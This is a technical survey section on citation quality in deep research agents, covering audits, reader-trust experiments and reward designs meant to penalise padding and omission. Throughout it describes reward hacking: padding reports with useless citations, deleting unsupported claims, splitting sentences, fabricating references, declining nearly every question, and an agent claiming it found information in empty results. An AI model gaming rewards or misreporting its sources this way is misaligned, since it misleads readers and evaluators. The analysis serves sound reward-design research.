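Citation count is a poor guide to citation quality here too. Gemini's agent had almost fourteen times as many effective citations as Grok's, with nearly the same accuracy. Sonar Reasoning Pro had few citations, and most of them were inaccurate. But a Gemini report would still contain about 25 inaccurate citations, compared with two in a Grok report.

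Neither measure covers claims without citations, so the benchmark can't detect under-citing. An agent could reach perfect accuracy by citing a source for one easily supported statement and leaving the rest of the report uncited.

The count of effective citations can also include redundant ones, because the judge merges repeated statements of a fact only when they cite the same page. If a report cites four pages for one fact and all four support it, the count rises by four. Used as a reward, this count would give credit for each effective citation and subtract nothing for failed ones. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) uses the same two measures, so it has the same limitations.

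### Sources that nobody needs

A direct test for redundancy has to compare each statement with all the listed sources, not just the cited ones. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ran such a test on nine public search and research systems, with results as of August 27, 2025. The 303 questions came from a website about public debates (168) and from experts in various fields (135). For each answer, a language model judged whether each listed source supported each statement, which took about 80,000 checks. Its verdicts correlated with human labels at 0.62 on 100 checks.

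In the table, "unsupported" is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports. "Source necessity" is meant to be the share of listed sources needed to support every statement that has any support.

| Deep research agent | Sources listed | Sources never cited (%) | Citations per statement | Citation accuracy (%) | Unsupported (%) | Source necessity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
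| GPT-5 | 18.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 79.1 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| YouChat | 57.2 | 66.3 | 0.8 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 63.2 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 32.6 | 0.3 | 62.1 | 90.2 | 31.2 |
| Perplexity | 7.7 | 57.5 | 0.2 | 58.0 | 97.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini | 33.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 50.3 | 53.6 | 33.1 |

GPT-5's agent has the most citations per statement and the highest accuracy, much like the dense citers in the previous comparison. But its reports average about 142 statements, which implies roughly 200 citations, about 40 of them inaccurate. Most relevant statements in the other agents' reports are not supported by any source listed.

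Venkit and colleagues call YouChat's behaviour "over-citation", but the excess is in its list of sources. Two thirds of the 57 listed sources are never cited in the text, which has less than one citation per statement. Citation precision wouldn't capture this excess, because it counts only citations attached to claims.

Low source necessity doesn't always mean redundancy, either. Perplexity's sources supported almost none of its relevant statements, so almost none could be necessary.

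The calculation may also fail to detect redundant sources. Venkit and colleagues identify the necessary sources with an algorithm for a related problem, minimum vertex cover, which finds the smallest set of sources and statements that touches every link between a source and a statement it supports. If two pages each support the same ten statements, one page would be enough, but the smallest such set contains both, so both count as necessary.

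Some of the published figures also seem incompatible. YouChat's answers average 53 statements. About 24 are relevant, and only about six of those have support, yet a source necessity of 63.2 percent implies that those six need around 36 sources. Gemini's row implies about five citations per answer but 28 different cited sources, and the paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3 percent instead of 50.3. Averaging over very different answers might explain part of this, but probably not all. In a revised version of the paper, Venkit and colleagues say they interpret the judge's results descriptively, not as ground truth.

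The audit also measures citation thoroughness, the share of all supporting statement-source pairs that an answer cites. It was 87.5 percent for GPT-5 and 9.1 percent for Perplexity. A low score can mean that a system left useful evidence uncited. But a perfect score requires citing every source that supports a statement, even if one would be enough, so a reward based on this measure would directly encourage redundant citations.

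### Disagreement between audits

Three products appear in more than one of these audits. The figures below are citation accuracy or citation precision, in percent.

| Product | Du and colleagues, April to May 2025 | Venkit and colleagues, August 2025 | Shao and colleagues, probably 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 78.0 | 79.1 | 77.4 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2 | 58.0 | 47.3 |
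| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4 | 50.3 | – |

OpenAI's agent scores about the same in each audit, although the version changed. Perplexity's has the best score of four agents in the first audit but scores below 50 percent in the third. The product may have become worse, but the questions, the judges and the rules for partial support also differ between audits. A single audit is therefore weak evidence about a product's usual citation quality, even with hundreds of questions.

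*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes results from DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity. The best system scored 65 percent on citation quality and 68 percent on factual accuracy, its two weakest areas. The paper itself studies links to pages that don't exist, a separate failure that scores for citation support may not detect.

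In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) studied another Ai2 product with a small set of queries. They found that its reports contained many in-text citations, but that the citation process was unstable, which makes results hard to reproduce. Citation counts from a single run may therefore be misleading.

### Why an audit can't identify the reward

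If an audit found that a product attaches four sources to every sentence, the auditors could not tell the cause from the reports alone. The reward might have taught the model to do this, but the model could also have copied the habit from example reports or followed an instruction from the company, or a separate program could have added the links after the text was written.

Changing GPT-5's search tools raised its citation precision by about as much as reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's. Ai2 ScholarQA, which cited most densely in that comparison, runs a fixed procedure around Claude Sonnet, a general-purpose model. Instructions also affect citation counts. Shao and colleagues told GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro to cite all claims from search results, so the counts don't show how often these models cite by default. Even with the same instruction, GPT-5 gave more than three times as many citations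 as Gemini.

Commercial products also change without notice, so Du and colleagues recorded their collection dates. They could not confirm whether Google had updated its agent while they were collecting its reports. A later audit might find more citations because of a new reward, a new model or a new search index.

Hirsch and colleagues studied open systems, where they could trace unsupported sentences in final reports to the component that introduced the error. In two systems with stronger models, the orchestrator, which assembles the report, mainly made citation errors, while the components that feed it mainly invented facts. In a system with a smaller model, every component invented facts. Tracing shows where a citation went wrong and can guide repairs, but it doesn't show why the model behaves that way.

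To isolate the effect of a citation reward, a developer would need to compare models trained with and without it, as in the DR Tulu comparison, but from the start of reinforcement learning. The developer would also need separate counts of supporting, redundant and irrelevant citations, and of omitted claims.

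## How readers and preference models respond to more citations

A citation added only to raise a training score may still be worth having if it helps readers. Readers' preferences can also shape training, because developers often train a reward model on people's choices between answers. The reward model predicts how much a person would like an answer, and its prediction serves as the reward. If people prefer answers with more sources regardless of what the sources contain, the model being trained could learn to over-cite even when its reward has no citation recall term.

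### The argument over redundant citations

Gao and colleagues argue that redundant citations should get full credit because several sources can make a statement more credible, and readers may appreciate them for critical claims such as medical advice. A second source also lets the reader check a claim when the first is behind a paywall or no longer available, and two studies that independently reached the same result are better evidence than one.

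That last benefit depends on the sources being independent. If four news sites copied the same press release, citing all four adds little to citing one. But each site supports the claim on its own, so ALCE would count all four citations as precise.

The main argument against extra citations is that they take readers time to check. Gao and colleagues value citation precision partly because it spares readers from reviewing unnecessary passages. The GPT-5 reports in the DeepTRACE audit had roughly 200 citations each. At one minute per citation, a reader would need more than three hours to check one report.

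Irrelevant citations waste more of that time than redundant ones. Suppose a claim has four citations:

- If all four support it, the reader can stop after opening one.
- If only one supports it, a reader who opens them in random order needs 2.5 on average to find it. A reader who opens just one will miss it three times out of four.
- If none supports it, the reader has to open all four to find out. The same claim with one citation would take a quarter of the time to reject.

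The reader can't tell in advance which case applies, which is a reason to discourage irrelevant citations strongly and redundant ones only mildly. How mildly depends on the use, as Qian and colleagues concluded. A patient may find a second independent study worth reading, while someone looking up the date a canal opened needs only one good page.

### Experiments on trust and checking

These costs and benefits matter most to readers who look at the sources, and few seem to. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers were ChatGPT responses cut to three sentences, and each person saw them with zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations to pages that a web search had returned for the answer, while others got citations taken at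 random from earlier participants' questions.

The citations appeared as numbers, and moving the mouse over a number showed the web address. Participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8 percent. This may overstate how often they checked sources, because a mouse can cross a number by accident, and someone who saw the address may not have read the page.

Among people who saw five citations, 58 percent checked at least once, compared with 25 percent of those who saw one. People may check more when the list is longer, but their mouse is also more likely to land on a longer list by accident.

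Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant, so almost all the benefit came from the first citation. An agent rewarded only for appearing trustworthy would gain little from adding a second.

Random citations raised trust less than real ones. In a regression that adjusted for participants' demographics, adding citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random subtracted 0.27, so random citations scored about 0.13 points higher than no citations. That gain is small relative to the standard errors of the two estimates, which are about 0.09 each. The analysis also seems to treat each person's ten ratings as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The evidence that citations raise trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that random citations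 do.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger test with 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated each answer on a seven-point scale that combined accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. One randomly chosen group saw reference links and another saw the same answers without them.

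The links raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.121. Both effects are small but clearly above zero. The links significantly raised trust on only three of the nine questions.

For seven of the questions, Li and Aral also compared answers with valid links to versions in which one link was replaced, with a broken link in five questions and a link to an irrelevant page in the other two. Trust fell by 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error allows for a loss of up to about 0.05, or half the gain from having links, so this result doesn't show that bad links are as good as valid ones. Because only one link changed, it is also weak evidence about answers whose citations are mostly useless.

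People who saw links spent 5.9 seconds longer on each page, over a baseline of roughly 50 seconds, and made 0.33 more clicks. Six seconds is too short to read most sources. Most of the extra time came in the first three questions, and the effect later faded. Participants whose first answer had an invalid link did not trust that answer or later ones significantly less.

Both experiments used short answers, and the participants were paid and had no stake in the answers. Someone who commissions a long report for work may check more carefully. But a reward model's training data often comes from people in a similar position to these participants.

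### Public votes in Search Arena

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured which of two answers people preferred, rather than how much they trusted a single answer. Visitors to a public website put a question to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better answer. The site collected 12,652 votes on 13 models between March 18 and May 8, 2025.

The analysis gives each answer a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

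P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The score combines the model's general strength with features of the answer, such as its length. The number of cited sources had a coefficient of 0.209 on a normalised scale, so an answer one unit higher on this scale would win about 55 percent of the time against an otherwise equal answer. The coefficient for length was 0.334, which corresponds to 58 percent. The citation effect was largest for questions that required analysis and was not significant for requests for guidance, such as help with debugging.

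Miroyan and colleagues then checked the citations in about 800 conversations. A language model classified each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Voters seem to have favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones.

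The study emphasizes that its findings are correlational. Answers with more citations may also be more complete, and the coefficient for cited sources doesn't appear to control for length. For some of the "irrelevant" citations, the page was loosely related or the model had inferred slightly more than the page supported. Readers could reasonably value some of those.

The best-liked systems do not always cite the most. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to win more votes in Search Arena although they cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning. In the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, raters gave YouChat the highest scores for perceived utility, although its answers often had no citations.

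*OmniScientist* (2025) describes a stronger effect in votes on machine-written literature reviews, where reviews with more citations consistently scored higher. The paper attributes this to a visual bias in which voters associate frequent references with expertise. But one review in its example cites only five works, which is a real weakness in a literature review, so the vote may have been sound.

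### Researchers' votes on scientific answers

Votes by researchers show a different pattern. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a similar voting site for questions about scientific literature, and recruited 102 researchers for its first phase. Both models in a comparison receive the same retrieved passages, so any difference in their citations comes from how they write rather than how they search.

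Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of these votes. They kept only pairs in which both answers had citations and the voter chose a winner. Their analysis holds constant the length of the answers and how much of their content is unique. It also separates two properties of citations:

- **Count** is the number of citations in the answer.
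- **Diversity** is the entropy of the sources, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the answer's citations that go to a given source. It is high when an answer spreads its citations over many sources.

An answer that cites four sources once each has a count of 4 and a diversity of 2. Citing each of them twice raises the count to 8 and leaves diversity at 2. Adding four new sources, each cited once, also raises the count to 8 but increases diversity to 3.

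Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four language models and asked them to pick the better one. Three were general models, and the fourth, Skywork, was trained specifically to judge answers. The table shows by how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead in diversity or count grows by one standard deviation.

| Judge | More diversity | Higher count |
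|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 | +5.2 | Not significant |
| Qwen 3 | +6.2 | Not significant |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 |

Researchers preferred a wider range of sources but fewer citations overall. A smaller set of 169 comparisons, by researchers who had doctorates or were studying for them, suggested the same preferences. Those raters also penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

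The two studies measure different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Search Arena's. When diversity stays fixed, a higher citation count mostly means citing the same sources again. Search Arena measures the number of sources cited, which is closer to diversity. Padding an answer with new sources raises both count and diversity, so its effect on a researcher's vote depends on how much each rises. The researchers may also have been better than Search Arena's voters at spotting unnecessary citations, and the studies used different statistical controls.

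The four models could not open the sources, so their stronger preference for diversity can't reflect better support. But they were told to consider whether answers used citations appropriately, which may have drawn their attention to the markers themselves.

### A preference model that sees only surface features

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested what a judge would favour if it never checked sources. The test was part of a study of whether post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor (a base model) into an assistant, leads models to invent citations. Models with 8 to 72 billion parameters answered 900 law, science and medicine questions from memory.

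In the main analysis, asking for at least two academic citations raised the estimated rate of answers with a fabricated citation from 34.2 to 73.7 percent in post-trained models. Asking for a long answer without mentioning citations raised the rate only to about 45 percent. The citation request did not raise the average rate in base models, although one base model added later did fabricate more.

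For the preference test, Naboulsi trained a simple statistical model on 14,400 answers from the Tülu 3 family, half of them from post-trained versions. The model used four features: the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, and how often they contained plausible author names and plausible venues. None measured whether the cited works existed.

Naboulsi then applied it to 3,600 pairs of answers from another model family, OLMo 2, with one answer in each pair from the base model and the other from the final post-trained model. As a control, Naboulsi also applied it to answers from two intermediate stages of post-training. Ties count as half a win for each side.

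| Pairs included | Prefers final model to base | Prefers later intermediate stage to earlier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Citation counts differ by at most one | 78.8% | 58.1% |
| Citation counts equal | 51.6% | 50.4% |

The preference for post-trained answers almost disappears when both answers have the same number of citations. Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewards the number of citations rather than how plausible they look. This comparison was not in the original plan. Naboulsi added it because the planned control, which limited the difference to at most one citation, still allowed pairs where one answer had no citations and the other had one. Such pairs were very common because base OLMo 2 averaged only 0.09 citations per answer.

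The equal-count result is limited evidence about style. Of the 904 pairs, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer had any citations. The preference model chose the post-trained answer in 38 of the other 48. Plausible formatting may therefore still matter when both answers have citations, but there are too few such pairs to say how much.

The preference model also seems to have been trained on which kind of model wrote each answer, rather than on people's ratings. So its results show that an evaluator that counts citations would favour post-trained models, but they can't show that human raters count citations.

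Naboulsi answers the title question with "possibly, but not proven". Ordinary instruction-following could explain why models invent references when someone asks for them. The experiment did not change the reward during training, so it cannot prove that the reward causes fabrication. The timing also points to causes other than reward. The odds of a fabricated citation were already ten times as high as in base models after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. They rose to 17 times as high after preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

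### What a reward model could learn from ratings

Developers commonly train reward models with the same formula that Miroyan and colleagues used to analyse votes, so a reward model trained on the Search Arena votes could learn to score irrelevant citations almost as highly as supporting ones. With such a model, adding a speculative citation could increase the expected reward even if the citation had no chance of supporting its sentence, whereas F1 or a summed reward requires a fair chance of support.

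This risk remains even if citations don't influence people's votes. Perhaps voters prefer complete answers, which happen to have more citations. A reward model learns whatever predicts the votes, and citation markers are easier to detect than completeness. The model being trained can then raise its reward by adding citation markers without making the answer more complete.

Training on votes like those of the SciArena researchers would discourage repeated citations to the same few sources. A model trained against Skywork might cite much less, and perhaps leave out citations that readers need. Even without an explicit recall term, a learned reward can thus favour more or fewer citations, depending on who gave the ratings and what they noticed.

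The same problem could affect deep research agents when a language model scores their reports for quality. Dr.Credit's agent loses 0.03 by adding a useless source to every claim, but it would recover that if those sources raised its quality score by 0.05. Useless sources are unlikely to raise the score much when the criteria require specific facts, but they could raise it more under a general criterion such as "well sourced".

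The most direct test would be to train a model on ratings and count its citations before and after, and Naboulsi's data come closest to this. Preference optimisation raised the average number of citations per answer by 53 to 75 percent in three groups of models, for example from 0.76 to 1.33 in OLMo 2. This could be because the training data favoured answers with more citations, but it could also be because the models wrote longer answers or followed the prompts that asked for citations more closely. The number barely changed in the final stage of post-training.

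## Formulas proposed to balance the two

A good citation reward would discourage padding without teaching the agent to drop claims or useful second sources. Each formula below achieves only part of this.

### F1 with a strict precision test

Li and Ng's Think&Cite writes an answer one sentence at a time. At each step it drafts three possible next sentences with their citations, scores the partial answers and explores the promising ones further. The score combines text quality and citation F1, which uses the strict leave-one-out test.

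That test penalises irrelevant and redundant citations but not omitted content. Deleting the four unsupported sentences from the ten-sentence draft would still give a perfect F1.

Li and Ng removed parts of the system in turn and tested it on ASQA with GPT-4o. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Expected answers covered | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.1 | 89.5 | 87.1 |
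| Without the citation score | 46.7 | 81.3 | 80.4 |
| Without the text-quality score | 47.1 | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| Without rethinking search queries | 46.5 | 83.6 | 80.3 |
| Without the tree of alternatives | 42.1 | 78.2 | 75.0 |

Using the citation score raised citation recall by 8.2 points and citation precision by 6.7. Coverage of expected answers also rose, so the gains did not come from leaving answers out. But they may be smaller than they look, because the same entailment classifier guided the search and produced the final scores, as in the best-of-four selection by Gao and colleagues.

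The experiment also can't show what the strict test contributed, because Li and Ng did not try ALCE's more lenient test instead. Padding a sentence with extra citations was hardly possible anyway, because each search returned three passages and a sentence could cite at most three.

### Paying each source for what it adds

Under the strict test, two sources that each support the whole claim both fail. Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, avoid this by also taking into account the order in which the model found its evidence. Their model answers questions about long texts and keeps a list of evidence that it can add to or cut. A second, frozen model measures the value of the list by how much better it predicts the correct answer:

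value = (prediction loss without evidence − loss with the list) / loss without evidence

Adding an item to the list then earns

0.6 × (rise in value when the item joined) + 0.4 × (fall in value if it left the final list)

The second part counts only when it is positive and the model kept the item. Suppose complete evidence has a value of 1, and ignore a limit that the formula places on the first part:

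| Items on the list | Reward for the first | Reward for the second |
|---|---|---|
| One complete source | 1.0 | – |
| Two complete sources | 0.6 | 0 |
| Two halves, worthless alone | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The duplicate earns nothing and reduces the first source's reward by 0.4, since the list's value no longer depends on either source alone. Two sources that prove a claim only in combination both earn a reward, even though the first looked useless when the model found it. The model also earns a reward for dropping an item if that raises the list's value.

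Gao and Marttinen compared the marginal reward with a more familiar one, the F1 between the model's final list and a list of correct evidence. Both versions also rewarded correct answers and let the model edit its list with the same actions. On LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long texts, the marginal reward led to higher scores than F1 at all three model sizes: 36.6 against 33.1 at 8 billion parameters, 43.5 against 40.3 at 14 billion, and 48.8 against 44.8 at 30 billion. The trained models also kept fewer distractors. These results concern a working list, not citations in a report, and the formula needs a known correct answer.

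*EG-GRPO* (2026) describes a simpler rule for search agents. Each training question comes with K facts that the agent needs to find, each worth 1/K. A judge finds the earliest retrieved text that supports each fact, and only the search step that produced it gets the credit. With five facts, a search that finds two new ones earns 0.4, and a later search that finds the same two again earns nothing but isn't penalized.

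### Caps on the number of citations

ALCE's cap of three citations per claim has little effect on the padded version of the draft. Two of its sentences have four citations each, so the cap removes two of the twenty. If those two are useless, removing them raises F1 from 0.53 to 0.57, so the cap slightly helps the agent that padded.

The cap matters more when an agent cites many sources in the hope that one will support the claim. In the earlier example, where each source has a 30 percent chance of supporting the claim, the cap would limit recall to 0.66 instead of 0.97. But the agent can double the number of citations it is allowed by splitting a sentence in two.

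The peer-review agent in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* is limited in how many times it can cite each source and how many references it can list. Its reward also subtracts a full point if even one reference does not match a paper that the agent retrieved. If each reference has a 95 percent chance of matching, two references will both match 90 percent of the time and five will all match 77 percent of the time, so each extra reference raises the risk of the penalty. This rule could easily teach an agent to cite nothing, but the reward also sets a minimum number of references, typically two.

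The reward adds half a point for reviews of 2,000 to 10,000 characters and subtracts half a point for others, so the agent gains nothing by writing only two sentences to avoid mistakes. After training, the score for citation format rose from −0.93 to 0.79, and the score for matching references rose from −0.82 to 0.86. Both scores use the training rules, so they mainly show that the model learned to follow those rules. The rules don't check whether a paper supports the remark that cites it, so a review that cites three real but irrelevant papers could pass.

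### A price for each citation

A price discourages padding more directly than a cap. In its simplest form, with λ as the price:

reward = (supported sentences − λ × citations) / sentences

Adding a citation to an unsupported sentence now raises the expected reward only if the citation's chance of supporting the sentence exceeds λ. At λ = 0.25, the draft scores 0.40, the padded version 0.30 and the careful repair 0.60. The threshold stays at 25 percent regardless of the quality of the rest of the answer, whereas under F1 it is lower for weaker answers.

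Adding a second good source lowers the reward by only 0.025 in a ten-sentence answer, and a report-quality score could outweigh that penalty where the extra source helps the reader. However, deletion scores 0.75, so a penalty on extra sources has to come with some protection against omission.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, combine a charge for bad citations with a reward for complete evidence. Their agent searches Wikipedia to answer questions that take several steps. They warn of "citation hacking", in which an agent cites every document it retrieved. A judge scores how much of the necessary evidence the citations contain and gives a penalty of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for irrelevant ones. The training program converts each score into z, the number of standard deviations above the average for 16 answers to the same question, and adds them up:

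2 × z(answer) + 3 × z(evidence coverage) − 1 × z(irrelevant citations)

Padding an answer with citations therefore increases the reward if it raises coverage by more than a third of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of extra penalty. Converting the penalty to a z-score can also obscure how bad the padding is. If 15 answers have no irrelevant citations and the sixteenth has some, the sixteenth gets a z-score of 3.9 whether its penalty is 0.25 or 1. The experiments vary the reward for declining to answer, so they don't test these three weights.

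Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cite What You Explore*, charge for gathering evidence rather than for citing it. Their system predicts whether a hospital patient will later develop a given disease, using facts from a medical database. The reward is

a × (improvement in the prediction) − b × (cost of searching) + c × (1 if the citations pass, otherwise 0)

The citations pass if there is at least one, each has enough support and a recorded origin, the list is within a maximum length, and no two express the same medical fact. But the program that compiles the list already removes duplicates, enforces the maximum length and uses only well-supported facts. The last term therefore seems mainly to reward having at least one citation.

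The system's treatment of duplicates is more useful for the problem of second sources. It groups statements of the same fact and cites one, but keeps the others on record, along with where each statement came from. A reader sees a single citation and can still find the additional evidence. Doing the same for web pages would require a judge that can tell when two pages make the same point, and preferably whether one copied the other.

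### Coverage terms

A coverage term discourages omission by dividing by the number of points the answer needs instead of the number of claims the agent wrote. If the question needs all ten points in the ten-sentence draft, coverage is the number of points stated with support divided by ten, and the divisor stays at ten even if the agent deletes sentences.

The first score in the table is the harmonic mean of coverage and citation precision. The second is the harmonic mean of those two measures and the share of the agent's own claims that have support.

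| Version | Coverage | Coverage and precision | With claim support added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Padding | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Uncite | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Repair | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Repair two claims, delete two | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Deletion now scores 0.75 instead of a perfect score, which is less than the agent gets for finding the two decisive sources. But under the first score, an agent loses nothing by leaving unsupported claims in the report, because removing their citations scores as well as removing the claims. A coverage term therefore works best when added to ordinary citation recall rather than replacing it. With all three parts, the agent scores highest by repairing the claims it can and deleting the rest.

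Coverage also limits the gains from filler and from splitting sentences, because neither adds a needed point. Adding ten copied facts that the question doesn't call for raises the first score from 0.67 to 0.72, compared with 0.84 under ordinary F1. Splitting the six supported sentences raises it to 0.71, compared with 0.80 under ordinary F1. The remaining gain comes from citation precision, since every new sentence brings another good citation. A developer could remove this gain by counting only citations on needed points and counting each point once.

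The points can also have different weights, as in the medical checklists that Ryu and colleagues used. If two of the ten points count three times as much as the others, supporting one of those two raises coverage by 0.21, while supporting any other point raises it by 0.07. The agent then has more reason to search for evidence on the central question than on a minor date.

All of this depends on a good list. An agent can still drop a true and useful claim without losing reward if the list doesn't include it, and if an item on the list is wrong, the agent earns reward for finding support for something false or irrelevant. DR Tulu partly addresses this by changing its rubrics during training.

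### Citation rewards that depend on a correct answer

When a question has a known answer, a developer can give the citation reward only if the model answers correctly. *Chaining the Evidence* calls its version CaRR and uses artificial questions that describe the answer through a chain of unnamed people, places and things. For example, the model might have to find which university a museum's architect attended, when the only clue to the museum is that its city once hosted a certain world's fair.

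Before training, a language model breaks the question into statements. Here there would be four: the city hosted the fair, the museum is in the city, the architect designed the museum, and the architect attended the university. A judge then checks the agent's final response in three steps:

1. The response must name everything the statement refers to, such as the city and the museum.
2. The cited pages, taken together, must fully support the statement with those names filled in.
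3. Other supported statements must link it to the final answer.

Suppose the response supports every statement except the one giving the museum's location. The statement about the fair then has no link to the university, so only two of the four statements count. The third step stops an agent from earning credit for naming a city that hosted the fair but has nothing to do with its answer.

The total reward is 0 for a wrong answer. For a correct one it is

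0.7 + 0.3 × (share of statements that count / best share in the group)

A correct answer with half the statements proved earns 0.85 if another answer in its group proved them all. Good citations can't make up for a wrong answer, and the agent loses part of the reward if it finds the answer by a shortcut and leaves the other statements unproved.

*Chaining the Evidence* tests several versions with a 4-billion-parameter model. The table shows the model's average percent accuracy on four benchmarks of difficult web searches when it could read and write up to 128,000 tokens.

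| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.3 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 28.7 |
| Citation weight 0.1 | 30.8 |
| Citation weight 0.3 | 36.6 |
| Citation weight 0.5 | 32.4 |
| Weight 0.3, without step 1 | 34.3 |
| Weight 0.3, without step 3 | 31.9 |
| Weight 0.3, wrong answers also eligible | 27.1 |

Restricting the citation reward to correct answers makes the largest difference. When wrong answers could also earn the reward, the model did worse than with no citation reward. Early in training, many groups contain few correct answers, so a well-cited wrong answer can score above the group's average, and the algorithm reinforces it. The full method also improved a 30-billion-parameter model by an average of 6.0 points over training on correct answers alone.

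The larger model shows little sign of padding its citations. On questions that all versions solved, the model trained only on correct answers cited 3.5 pages and proved 4.0 connected statements out of about ten. With the citation reward, it cited 4.3 pages and proved 5.2 statements. Cited pages rose by 23 percent and proved statements by 30 percent, so the extra pages seem to have contributed evidence.

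The formula would not have penalised padding with useless pages, though, because the judge pools all the cited pages. The only safeguard is that the program reads at most 20 cited addresses, a limit the paper says is meant to stop agents from citing pages in bulk. The reward also does not cover claims outside the question's own statements, so an agent could leave them unsupported.

CaRR needs questions with a known answer and a chain of clues, which most requests for a research report lack. Still, some of the benefit seems to carry over to reports. On DeepResearch Bench, the 30-billion-parameter model's reports scored 42.0 for quality after training with CaRR, compared with 39.3 after training on correct answers alone. Those scores don't include citation accuracy.

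### Testing whether the agent used its sources

A citation can support a claim even if the agent ignored the page when writing it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, try to reward actual use. After each search, their agent has to state whether the results were helpful and, if so, list the identifiers of the ones it relied on. The reward averages three parts:

- **Valid citations:** +1 for a step whose statement is in the right format and whose identifiers exist, and −1 otherwise.
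- **Sensitivity to evidence:** the change in the agent's probability of answering "helpful" when the program alters the results.
- **The answer:** a mix of how well the cited evidence supports it and whether it is correct.

For the second part, the program picks one step from each attempt. If the agent called the results helpful, the program replaces the cited text with text on another subject and rewards the agent by how much its probability of "helpful" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7, and no change gives no reward. If the agent called the results unhelpful, the program inserts a passage that looks relevant and gives a larger reward for a larger rise in that probability.

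This discourages citing results without reading them. SelfCite also removes cited text to compute its reward, but it measures the effect on the claim rather than on a statement about helpfulness. Because of that difference, an agent could earn the sensitivity reward just by recognising whether a text is on topic. The inserted passage does not have to be true. The program also replaces a step's cited texts together, so it can't detect one useless citation beside a useful one.

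Ma and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter agent with one that had the same search tools but was rewarded only for format and correct answers. On average across seven sets of questions, a judge marked 67.4 percent of their agent's answers correct and 60.2 percent of the other's. Their agent first learned from examples generated by GPT-5, which may have helped, although a version trained only on those examples did much worse than either agent.

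In one demonstration, they replaced the text of the search results with the single word "content". The ordinary agent reported that it had found the information, while the agent trained with their reward called the result unhelpful and tried another tool. The reward is meant to teach this behavior, but neither the example nor the accuracy figures measure how many unnecessary citations the answers contain.

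### Weights that adapt during training

The answer part of Ma and colleagues' reward shifts from evidence to correctness as the agent improves. The weight on evidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−κ × (threshold − average correctness)))

The weight on evidence falls as the agent gets more answers right, and is one half when average correctness reaches the threshold. A larger κ makes the change more abrupt. Keeping the two weights equal throughout slowed learning and lowered final performance, and removing the evidence term often made training collapse. A low final weight on evidence could be risky for a report-writing agent, since DR Tulu's citation performance dropped after its developers switched off the citation reward.

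Zhang and colleagues adapt a payment for leaving something out, in this case a whole answer. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and declining to answer earns an amount that depends on the question. It starts from

1 − p^0.2

where p is how often the model got that question right before this stage of training. Declining earns 0.13 if the model was right half the time and 0.45 if it was right only 5 percent of the time. If the agent declines more often than expected across a batch of questions, the payment falls.

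The adjustment matters because even a small fixed reward for declining can stop a model from learning to answer. When declining always earned 0.05, a model without prior imitation training ended up declining 99.9 percent of questions, although the same model learned to answer about half of them correctly without this reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to declining being much easier than searching.

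With the adaptive reward for declining and prior imitation training, the agent declined 19.2 percent of questions. Of the answers it gave, 66.2 percent were correct, up from 55.9 percent without a reward for declining. Its overall accuracy fell only from 55.2 to 52.9 percent. A developer who wants an agent to omit doubtful claims from a report could face the same danger, because omitting a claim is also much easier than finding evidence for it.

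### What each remedy covers

The table describes each mechanism separately. Developers can combine them, for example by using a coverage term to discourage omission and a small penalty for padding.

| Remedy | Padding | Omission | Claim splitting | Useful second sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with strict leave-one-out precision | Penalises irrelevant and redundant citations | Still rewards deletion | Still rewards it | Penalised heavily: both sources fail |
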